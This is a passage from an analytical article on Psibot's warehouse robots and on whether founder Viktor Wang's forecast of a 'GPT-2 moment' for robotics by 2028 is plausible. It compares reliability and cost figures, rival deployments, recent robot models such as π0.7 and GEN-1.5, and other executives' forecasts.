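Companies can also easily work out whether a warehouse robot is worth the money. Xi Yue, a co-founder of the robot maker Robotera, says in Cailian Press's *这届WRC的机器人开始“上班” 已经有场景能算清ROI了* (2026) that logistics companies have clear requirements for speed, accuracy and working hours, and will pay for a robot that meets those requirements at the right price.

Investment from Lens and Tuopu may weaken Psibot's original reason for avoiding factories, since manufacturers that own part of Psibot have more reason to share their data. But access to factories doesn't solve the problem of precision, and phone assembly requires far more of it than sorting shirts.

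### Two arms, two hands and four wheels

The ψ-SynRobot stands up to 180 cm tall on four wheels that let it move in any direction. Each arm can lift 5 kg and the battery lasts more than eight hours, compared with 3 kg and five hours for Psibot's older robot. Wheels suit a flat warehouse floor, but the robot can't climb a slope steeper than five degrees.

Customers can choose five-fingered hands with 11 or 21 degrees of freedom and optional touch sensors. The fingers let the robot use tools made for people. Psibot lists barcode scanners, magnetic pens and suction tools, and says the robot can also apply labels and load parts into a machine's holders.

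The specifications suggest that the hands are better suited to handling clothes than to assembling phones. Psibot says the arm can position itself to within 0.1 mm, but gives a maximum backlash of 5 mm in either direction at the fingertips of its 21-joint hand. Backlash is looseness in the mechanism that lets a finger move while its motor stays still. A few millimetres hardly matter when the hand is gripping a shirt, but they could ruin the fit of phone parts unless the grip takes up the slack or the robot corrects for it.

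### How to tell whether a robot earns its keep

A warehouse manager needs at least five measurements:

- *Items per hour* is the number of items the robot finishes, averaged over a whole shift, including stoppages and charging.
- *Success rate* is the share of items it handles correctly.
- *Human interventions per hour* is how often someone has to help.
- *Hours between failures* is the average working time between breakdowns that need a repair.
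- *Cost per item* is the full hourly cost of the robot, including repairs and human help, divided by the items it finishes in an hour.

Psibot claims up to 99.9% accuracy and 30 days of continuous work for the ψ-SynRobot. It doesn't define accuracy or say whether the 30 days include charging, though they presumably do if the robot runs on its battery. The manual gives no figures for the robot's items per hour, intervention rate or cost. It does claim 3,000 hours between failures for a separate machine that records training data while a person steers it, but that is little evidence of how a robot would perform alone in a warehouse.

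A high success rate can still mean a lot of interruptions. In this invented example, a robot attempts 500 items in each hour of running time and handles 99% of them correctly:

500 × (1 − 0.99) = 5 failures an hour

That is one failure every 12 minutes. Suppose each failure stops the robot for the two minutes a worker needs to restart it. Every 60 minutes of work then brings 10 minutes of stoppages, so the robot finishes 495 items in 70 minutes, or about 424 an hour. One worker could look after at most seven such robots, and only if they never stopped at the same time.

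At a 99.9% success rate, the robot fails once every two hours and finishes about 491 items an hour. One worker could look after as many as 61 such robots. But if failures are independent, a robot has only about a 2% chance of handling 4,000 items, roughly a full shift, without failing.

Psibot says its models can recover from problems in a task by themselves, but it does not say how often they succeed. A robot that notices a dropped shirt and picks it up again needs less help from people. Mistakes that go unnoticed may be worse than stoppages, because the robot keeps working and the wrong shirt goes to a customer.

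Success rates can also leave out damage. A robot might put a shirt in the right box after tearing the shirt's bag, for example. In a November 2026 survey of robot hands, Pei concludes that completing a task doesn't establish that the robot did it in a physically correct way or is ready for deployment. Pei recommends recording force, precision, damage, interventions and delays along with the outcome, and finds little evidence so far about how reliable these hands are over long periods.

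### The cost of worn-out hands

Robot hands may be the biggest obstacle to making money. Standards that China's industry ministry issued in February 2026 call for their motorised joints to last at least 10,000 hours. Lü reports that buyers and makers typically work to a standard of 1,000–2,000 hours, or about 200,000 operations. Hands with many joints and touch sensors often last only weeks, or two to three months, in continuous industrial work.

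The 30 days of continuous work that Psibot claims would be demanding by that standard. At 500 items an hour, the robot would handle 360,000 items. If its two hands shared the work equally, each would handle 180,000, nearly all of a typical hand's working life. Psibot does not say how long its hands last.

To see how this affects the cost, suppose the robot in the invented example costs $45,000 without its hands and works 5,000 hours a year for three years, which comes to $3 an hour. Suppose also that the worker who helps it earns $5 an hour. These figures are invented, but the price of the hands is real. Pei reports that a hand with 22 degrees of freedom is available for about $6,500, and the robot needs two.

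| Success rate | Life of each hand | Total cost per hour | Items per hour | Cost per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1,500 hours | $12.38 | 424 | 2.9 cents |
| 99.9% | 1,500 hours | $11.75 | 491 | 2.4 cents |
| 99% | 10,000 hours | $5.01 | 424 | 1.2 cents |
| 99.9% | 10,000 hours | $4.38 | 491 | 0.9 cents |

A person who sorts 500 items an hour for $5 costs one cent per item. With these numbers, the robot is cheaper only if it is very reliable and its hands last 10,000 hours, and longer-lasting hands save much more than a better success rate. Higher wages or cheaper hands would make the robot more competitive. Psibot could also use its simpler hand for jobs that don't need 21 joints.

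The robot in the last row would save about $3.53 an hour and take 31 months to pay back its $45,000 price, which might still be too long for a buyer. Yicai's *中国机器人下一站* (2026) cites an IDC survey in which more than 80% of manufacturers wanted their money back within two years. The article, which is favourable to the robot maker Lingdong Tongyong (聆动通用), reports that the company's customers accept up to 36 months but also expect six to 12 months without a breakdown.

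### Other companies' robots

Robotera has published much more about its work than Psibot has. Its robots pick up small parcels, turn them over and place them on a conveyor belt. According to Caijing's *星动纪元机器人规模化投入物流行业* (2026), they work for China Post, SF Express and others at more than ten logistics centres in five provinces. Xi says moving the system to a new site now takes less than a week, down from about two months.

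Robotera has had 45 robots on trial in live operations at China Post's centre in Hangzhou since September. CFi's *星动纪元45台机器人落地杭州邮区 物流商业化迈出关键一步* (2026) reports that their rate rose during testing from 1,200 parcels an hour to more than 1,500. CFi doesn't specify whether this is per robot or per workstation, but it can't sensibly be the total for all 45, because each would then handle only about one parcel every two minutes. If each robot handles 1,500 parcels an hour, a 99% success rate would mean 15 failures per robot every hour. CFi cites analysts who want to see the cost per parcel, the share of misplaced parcels and the number of human interventions.

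The American warehouse operator GXO and Apptronik, the American maker of the humanoid robot Apollo, will begin expanded trials in 2027, according to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026). If the robots meet agreed targets for productivity, safety and operations, the companies intend to deploy up to 1,000 over four years, and GXO would pay for them as a service. The two have worked together since 2024, so even a well-resourced customer can spend three years on development and trials before a first deployment.

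Boston Dynamics' Stretch, a specialised robot that unloads boxes from trailers and containers, is much further along. The fleet now unloads about 800,000 boxes a week, according to Robotics & Automation News' *Boston Dynamics says its Stretch robots have autonomously unloaded 50 million boxes* (2026).

| Company | Work | Published scale or result | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston Dynamics | Unloading boxes | 50 million boxes | Commercial use |
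| Robotera | Feeding parcels onto conveyors | 45 robots in Hangzhou, over 1,500 parcels an hour in tests | Trial in live operations |
| GXO and Apptronik | Picking, packing and moving goods | Up to 1,000 robots over four years | Conditional plan |
| Magic Atom | Sorting mixed products | 99% success | Exhibition demonstration |
| Psibot | Scanning and sorting clothes | No items per hour or number of robots | Pilots |

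Almost all of these figures come from the companies themselves. X Square Robot (2026) likewise announced its demonstration in working logistics operations in August. Stretch's total is the most useful because it covers years of work at customers' sites, but boxes are much easier to handle than loose clothes. Magic Atom's 99% comes from a wheeled sorting machine, so it isn't a fair comparison for a five-fingered hand either.

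Psibot is stuck at the trial stage, which is common in embodied AI. Yicai cites industry insiders who say that more than 80% of embodied AI projects haven't got past the proof-of-concept stage. It also cites a Chinese government research institute's finding that only about 18% of the 22,000 humanoid robots shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026, or about 4,000, went to manufacturing and logistics.

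Zhu told Lü that some robots now feed parcels at close to human speed, but that some fail after about six hours. He expects parcel-feeding robots to be more widely used by about spring 2027, and robots that sort goods into compartments for individual orders to reach wider use later. Psibot also offers parcel feeding, but its clothing work sounds closer to the sorting task, which is harder.

### Safety around workers

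A warehouse robot has to be safe even when its policy chooses the wrong movement. Psibot's older robot weighs 150 kg, and the new one can travel at 1.5 metres a second, a brisk walking pace. The new robot has an emergency stop button, laser sensors in its base, arm joints that control force, and joint brakes that can stop an arm from falling when the power goes off.

These features are sensible, but a list of parts isn't enough to tell how close to the robot people can safely work. Psibot's manual mentions no safety certificate and doesn't explain what the robot does when someone steps in front of it. Lingdong Tongyong's warehouse robot, by comparison, has a Chinese robot certificate and approval under European machinery rules, according to Yicai.

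Lingdong Tongyong also uses a world model for safety. Before the robot moves, the model predicts the consequences, and a separate set of fixed rules can block the action. Without these rules, a dangerous movement would go ahead if the model wrongly predicted a safe outcome. Psi-W0 could in principle make similar predictions, but Psibot describes using it for training, testing and checking data, not for stopping a robot at work.

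## The forecast of a "GPT-2 moment" within two years

Psibot's robots are still in trials, but its founder, Viktor Wang, expects a leap in the models that control such robots by the summer of 2028. According to The Next Web, he predicted in July 2026 that embodied AI would reach its "GPT-2 moment" within two years.

The Next Web credits Bloomberg with the news of Psibot's funding round but doesn't say who interviewed Wang. Al Bayan, which also cites Bloomberg on the round, paraphrased similar remarks the same day. Wang probably made the remarks to Bloomberg, though neither outlet confirms this.

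### Does China have the better data?

Wang also said that even Silicon Valley's frontier labs, such as OpenAI and Meta, "don't have good data". Al Bayan reports that he called data China's biggest competitive advantage in the field. The Next Web reports that he also sees data as a bottleneck, because it is hard to collect enough good recordings.

Neither report gives evidence of what recordings OpenAI and Meta have. Even if Wang is right about them, other American companies have plenty. Dyna Robotics trained on more than a million hours of human video, and NVIDIA has given away 100,000 hours of its million-hour collection. Pei cites reports of companies that have from 270,000 to more than 500,000 hours recorded on wearable devices.

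China more plausibly has an advantage in the cost and speed of recording data. The claim also suits Psibot, which was raising money to collect this kind of data.

Wang doesn't define a "GPT-2 moment" in either report. The Next Web takes it to mean that machines start to generalise about the physical world, while Al Bayan describes a big leap like the one language models brought. Whether he is right depends heavily on the definition, and GPT-2 was less capable than its reputation suggests.

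### What GPT-2 could do in 2019

Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, describe a model with 1.5bn parameters. They trained it on 40 gigabytes of text from about 8 million web pages, which they chose by following links that Reddit users had rated highly. The model had only to predict the next word, or more precisely the next fragment of a word. It learned to estimate the probability of a whole text as

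p(text) = p(word 1) × p(word 2 | word 1) × p(word 3 | words 1 and 2) × …

Predicting words can teach a model other tasks because people demonstrate those tasks in ordinary writing. For example, a page that quotes a French sentence and then explains it in English shows the model how to translate. To get a summary from GPT-2, researchers put "TL;DR:", an internet label for a short version, after an article and let the model continue. Researchers call it *zero-shot* when a model does a task without training on examples prepared for that task.

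GPT-2's zero-shot results ranged from record-breaking to poor:

| Task | GPT-2 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing the last word of a passage | 63% | 59%, previous record |
| Working out what an ambiguous word refers to | 71% | 64%, previous record |
| Answering questions about a passage | 55 points | 89 points, people |
| Translating French into English | 11.5 points | 33.5 points, best system trained without paired translations |
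| Answering factual questions from memory | 4% | 30–50%, systems that could look up documents |

GPT-2's summaries were barely better than three sentences picked at random from the article. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) reports that GPT-2 wrote reasonable passages about half the time on familiar topics and sometimes described fires burning under water. Radford and colleagues considered its zero-shot performance "far from use-able" in practice.

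GPT-2 was impressive because one model could attempt all these tasks. It could even translate a little, although the researchers had tried to remove non-English pages from its training data and only about 10 megabytes of French remained. Larger versions also did better. The researchers trained four sizes, and the largest answered about five times as many factual questions correctly as the smallest.

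Wang is forecasting a moment like GPT-2's, in which specialists see a model do, however badly, many things that no model of its kind could do before. ChatGPT, which millions of ordinary people found useful, came out in late 2022, nearly four years after GPT-2. A robot could reach the GPT-2 stage and still be of no use in a warehouse.

### Three tests for July 2028

GPT-2's record suggests three ways to judge the forecast when the two years are up:

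1. *New tasks.* One model attempts many tasks without training on examples of them. An outside laboratory could choose 100 tasks after the model's training had ended, and give the robot 20 attempts at each.
2. *Predictable progress.* The developer uses smaller training runs to predict how well a model with more data will do on those tasks, and the prediction turns out to be roughly right.
3. *Crude generality.* The robot often fails, but its failures are recognisable attempts at the right task. Told to wipe a pair of headphones, it should at least bring the cloth to them.

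The pass mark for new tasks should be low, since GPT-2 got 96% of the factual questions wrong. Completing a quarter of the attempts would be reasonable. Because Psibot is betting on data, it makes sense to test progress by whether more data helps. That test is stricter than the GPT-2 precedent, since Radford and colleagues varied the size of the model but not the amount of text.

### Robots that try something new

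In April 2026 Physical Intelligence released π0.7, a vision-language-action model with about 5bn parameters (Ai, Amin and colleagues, *π0.7*, 2026). Each training example can include notes on the robot's speed, the quality of the work and any mistakes. With these notes, the model can learn from clumsy or failed attempts without copying them, because engineers ask for high quality and no mistakes when the robot is working.

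π0.7 often succeeded more than 90% of the time on tasks from its training. On new tasks, or familiar tasks with a robot that had never done them, it succeeded between 60% and 80% of the time. The new tasks included pressing the plunger on a French press, scooping rice into a cooker and wiping headphones with a cloth.

In the most striking test, π0.7 had to fold a shirt with a pair of large industrial arms. Physical Intelligence had no recordings of those arms folding laundry, only recordings of other robots. π0.7 succeeded 80% of the time. Ten experienced operators, also trying the task on those arms for the first time, succeeded 80.6% of the time by remote control.

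A small world model helped with this. It generates pictures of how the scene should look a few seconds later, and π0.7 chooses movements to match them. The pictures improved the shirt folding. They were also critical when the researchers told a robot to move food from a microwave to a fridge, because its training data only showed food going the other way. These results support Wang's enthusiasm for world models, although this model predicts goals and Psi-W0 predicts the consequences of a chosen movement.

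π0.7 couldn't complete longer tasks when given only the overall instruction. Physical Intelligence reported that a robot told to load a sweet potato into an air fryer did part of the job after some false starts but didn't finish. It did much better when a person talked it through each step. The researchers could then use those step-by-step instructions to train a second model that guided the robot without a person.

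Live in the Future's *Physical Intelligence Trained Its Robot on 2 Air Fryer Episodes* reports that success on the air-fryer task rose from 5% to 95% after researchers spent about half an hour improving the wording of their explanation. A factory might not have anyone with the skill to do that.

It is also hard to tell whether a task is really new. Ai and colleagues found two air-fryer episodes in their training data, one of a robot pushing the appliance closed and one of a robot putting a plastic bottle inside. They acknowledge that related skills may be hidden elsewhere in such a large dataset, but reasonably argue that generality consists of recombining familiar skills. GPT-2 also learned its French from small amounts of text that its developers had not meant to include.

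Generalist AI took a different approach with GEN-1.5, which it announced in August. A person demonstrates a task once instead of describing it in words. Generalist AI's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* explains that the model has a 30-second memory of what it has seen and done. Engineers put a 3- to 12-second demonstration into that memory, and the robot then does the task without further training.

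The robot succeeded 59% of the time on average across ten short tasks, such as opening jars and taking money from a wallet. Ten small training updates on five minutes of demonstrations raised the average to 83%. Generalist says it hadn't trained the model to learn from demonstrations in this way. In another experiment, the model had learned to sweep a block into a bowl with a brush, and it used a banana when it had no brush.

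GEN-1.5 needs an example, so its result isn't zero-shot. The comparison with GPT-2 is still good, because GPT-2 also received examples of English sentences paired with French ones before its translation test.

| Model | Help with the new task | Tasks | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.7 | An instruction, sometimes with predicted pictures | Short new tasks, or familiar ones on a new robot | 60–80% |
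| GEN-1.5 | One demonstration | Ten short tasks | 59% |
| GEN-1.5 | Five minutes of demonstrations and ten training updates | Ten short tasks | 83% |
| DreamZero | An instruction | New tasks, one-armed robot | 23% (9 of 40 attempts) |

### Has the moment already arrived?

Sergey Levine, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, seems to think the GPT-2 moment may already have arrived. According to Live in the Future, he compared π0.7's abilities to GPT-2's story about unicorns in the Andes, which surprised researchers because nobody had taught the model to write such things. Levine benefits from the comparison, since his company has been raising money at rising valuations. But The Information's *Robots Are in Their GPT-2 Era* makes the same comparison, while noting that robots still struggle to untangle cables and chop vegetables. The robotics writer Chris Paxton sees hints of a "GPT moment"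 in robots' ability to learn from a demonstration, in *In-Context Learning Results Hint at a “GPT Moment” for Robotics* (2026).

These models generalize, but crudely. A robot that gets only halfway through loading an air fryer, or improvises by sweeping with a banana, is still acting in a way that makes sense for the task.

π0.7 also goes a long way towards passing the test of new tasks. Its success rate is well above a quarter, but its developers chose the tasks, and there were far fewer than 100. No standard test exists that would let outsiders compare it with other models. That may change, because Physical Intelligence opened a trial service in October through which other developers can adapt its models and run them on their own robots.

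The evidence for predictable progress is weaker. In NVIDIA's EgoScale experiments, a model's errors fell steadily as it trained on more human video, and the robot's scores rose. Generalist reports that GEN-1.5's prediction errors were still falling after eight months of training. But the company changed the model's design during that time as well as adding data, so the improvement can't be credited to data alone.

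Ai and colleagues' results also make it hard to predict what a robot will be able to do from hours of data alone, even for a developer that knows its collection will grow tenfold. When they removed the most varied fifth of their data, π0.7 did much worse on new tasks than when they removed a random fifth. In a laundry test, a version trained without notes on quality could get worse as the researchers added more lower-quality data.

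Two of the three tests therefore look within reach or already passed, with 19 months to go. If by a "GPT-2 moment" Wang means what GPT-2 actually achieved, his forecast is less daring than it sounds and will probably come true.

The outlook is different if he means robots like Psibot's. π0.7's robots all had simple two-fingered grippers, and GEN-1.5's human demonstrators used handheld grippers. Pei finds little evidence that skills involving a lot of contact can transfer between differently shaped robot hands without further training. Psibot has not published a success rate for Psi-R2 on any task outside its training. It prepares the model for phone assembly with demonstrations on a real robot, whereas GPT-2 was remarkable because it could perform tasks without that kind of specialised training.

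### The 100,000-year data gap

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, doubts that robots will improve as fast as chatbots did. In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics* (2025), he argues that robots lack data comparable to what language models learned from. He gets the 100,000-year figure by converting the words and images used to train a large model into time, according to a summary of a talk he gave at NYU. Van der Hoeven, in *Humanoid robots are advancing but face a massive data gap*, explains it as the time one person would need to read the text.

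A rough calculation is consistent with the figure. Someone who reads 240 words a minute, day and night, would read about 126 million words a year, or 12.6 trillion in 100,000 years. People estimate that recent large language models learned from about that much text.

Psibot's target of a million hours equals 114 years of continuous recording. By Goldberg's measure, Psibot would have to collect nearly 900 times that much to match a modern language model's training data.

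But GPT-2 learned from far less text than modern models do. Its 40 gigabytes contained about 6.7bn words, at roughly six bytes per word, which the same reader could finish in 53 years of reading nonstop. Psibot's million hours would last about twice as long. So while the data gap is a good reason to doubt that robots will soon have a ChatGPT moment, it is a weak reason to doubt a GPT-2 moment.

An hour of reading and an hour of packing boxes are not equally informative, because writers leave out most repetition, while a recording of a shift might show the same movement 500 times. The calculation also ignores the differences between human and robot hands, a problem with no equivalent in text. If Psibot's recordings are a tenth as useful per hour as text, a million hours would fall well short of GPT-2's training data.

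Goldberg's solution is to combine AI with conventional engineering. His talk *How to Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics* (2025) proposes building robots that are useful enough for companies to buy now, then collecting data as the robots work. Goldberg is chief scientist at Ambi Robotics and Jacobi Robotics, so he has a financial interest too. The Robot Report describes a heated debate among roboticists over whether to rely on more data or on this kind of engineering. Psibot is trying to do both, but it has too few robots at work to supply much data yet.

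### Touch, slow tests and worn-out hands

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the vacuum-cleaner maker iRobot, argued in 2025 that humanoid robots won't become dexterous by learning from video of people. Human hands depend on thousands of touch sensors in the skin, and engineers have no well-established way to capture touch, as they do for sound and images. Even a million hours of video could therefore miss the information that matters most. Brooks also co-founded Robust.AI, which makes wheeled warehouse robots without hands, so he isn't disinterested either.

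Some evidence from 2026 supports him. In Cao and colleagues' experiments, adding force readings to human recordings made a robot much better at delicate tasks. But π0.7 receives only camera images and joint positions, and robots running it can still peel vegetables, make espresso and fold laundry, so touch evidently isn't necessary for every skilled task. Touch may matter more for a five-fingered hand that has to turn a small part or press a cover into place, because the fingers often hide the object from the camera.

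Psibot's gloves record touch, which partly answers Brooks. But Psi-R2 receives no touch data when it controls a robot, and Pei finds only limited evidence that what a model learns from one kind of touch sensor carries over to another.

Testing robots is also slow because someone has to reset the table between attempts, whereas OpenAI could run GPT-2 on thousands of questions without that work. At the pace of the OpenVLA tests, giving a robot 20 attempts at each of 100 tasks would take 80 hours of human work. The average success rate across all tasks would be quite precise, but the result for a single task could easily be off by 20 percentage points.

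Practice on real robots also wears out their hands, though world models such as Psi-W0 could replace some of that practice. Wear is a bigger obstacle to selling robots than to showing that one model can attempt many tasks, because a research result in 2028 would need only a few robots to work for a few weeks in a laboratory.

### What other companies forecast

Most of Wang's rivals talk about a ChatGPT moment, and several expect it before he expects a GPT-2 moment. In January 2026, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that "the ChatGPT moment for robotics is here" (Fortune, 2026). NVIDIA sells the chips that robot companies use to train their models. Huang's claim was premature by any definition that involves mass public use.

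Wang Xiaogang, chairman of the Chinese start-up ACE Robotics, told Chen (2026) of Reuters that he expects the ChatGPT moment by the end of 2027 because of world models and better data. He expects broad commercial use to take another four to five years. The head of Spirit AI, another Chinese developer of robot models, expects humanoids to do most general tasks on spoken instructions as soon as 2027, but he thinks useful household robots will take much longer, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese 'robot brain' startup sees ChatGPT-style breakthrough as soon as next year* (2026).

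Abhinav Gupta, co-founder and president of the American company Skild AI, expects robots to spread in stages rather than in a single moment. In The Next Web's *The “GPT moment” for robots is already here* (2026), he says that companies have to install robots one at a time, whereas millions of people can start using an app at once. He expects robots to fill factories and warehouses first, then appear in airports and shopping centres, and finally in homes. He thinks this process will begin over the next 12 to 18 months.

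Gupta's description of how robots will spread is realistic, but it makes his forecast hard to disprove. If a few more warehouses buy robots by early 2028, he can say the process has begun. Skild is valued at more than $14bn and says hundreds of robots already run its software, so a definition based on installing more robots favours the company.

Wang Xingxing, the founder of the robot maker Unitree, gave the clearest definition of a "ChatGPT moment" at the World Robot Conference in August. He said it will come when a robot can go into an unfamiliar place or home and handle about 80% of tasks from spoken or written instructions. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *CEO of viral backflipping robot company says robots are still years from ‘ChatGPT moment’*, reports that Wang expects this to take two to three years at the fastest and five or even ten at the slowest. A year earlier, Wang had said five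 years at most.

π0.7's success rate of 60–80% on new tasks may look close to that definition, but most of those tasks were short and its developers chose them. Household jobs usually have several steps, so a robot would need to be much more reliable at each one. Wang Xingxing admitted that Unitree's robots still need retraining for every new task and can go wrong in the last few centimetres or millimetres of a movement.

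He had just taken Unitree public, so he had a financial reason to sound optimistic. His longer estimate is therefore more credible than a prediction of quick success from someone raising money.

| Speaker | Forecast | Expected date | Financial interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jensen Huang, NVIDIA | ChatGPT moment | Already here in January 2026 | Sells chips to robot developers |
| Head of Spirit AI | Most general tasks on spoken instructions | As soon as 2027 | Develops robot models |
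| Wang Xiaogang, ACE Robotics | ChatGPT moment | End of 2027 | Develops robot models |
| Abhinav Gupta, Skild AI | Start of a gradual spread | Between August 2027 and February 2028 | Sells robot software |
| Viktor Wang, Psibot | GPT-2 moment | July 2028 | Was raising money for data and models |
| Wang Xingxing, Unitree | 80% of tasks in an unfamiliar place | Between 2028 and 2036 | Owns shares in a listed robot maker |

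Only Wang Xingxing's forecast in the table is more cautious than Viktor Wang's, and the two are compatible. ChatGPT came out three years and nine months after GPT-2. If robots took as long to make the same progress, a GPT-2 moment in July 2028 would be followed by a ChatGPT moment in about April 2032, the middle of Wang Xingxing's range. Psibot's investors would then wait almost six years from the July announcement for robots that the public finds useful, though a robot that does one warehouse job well could make money much sooner.
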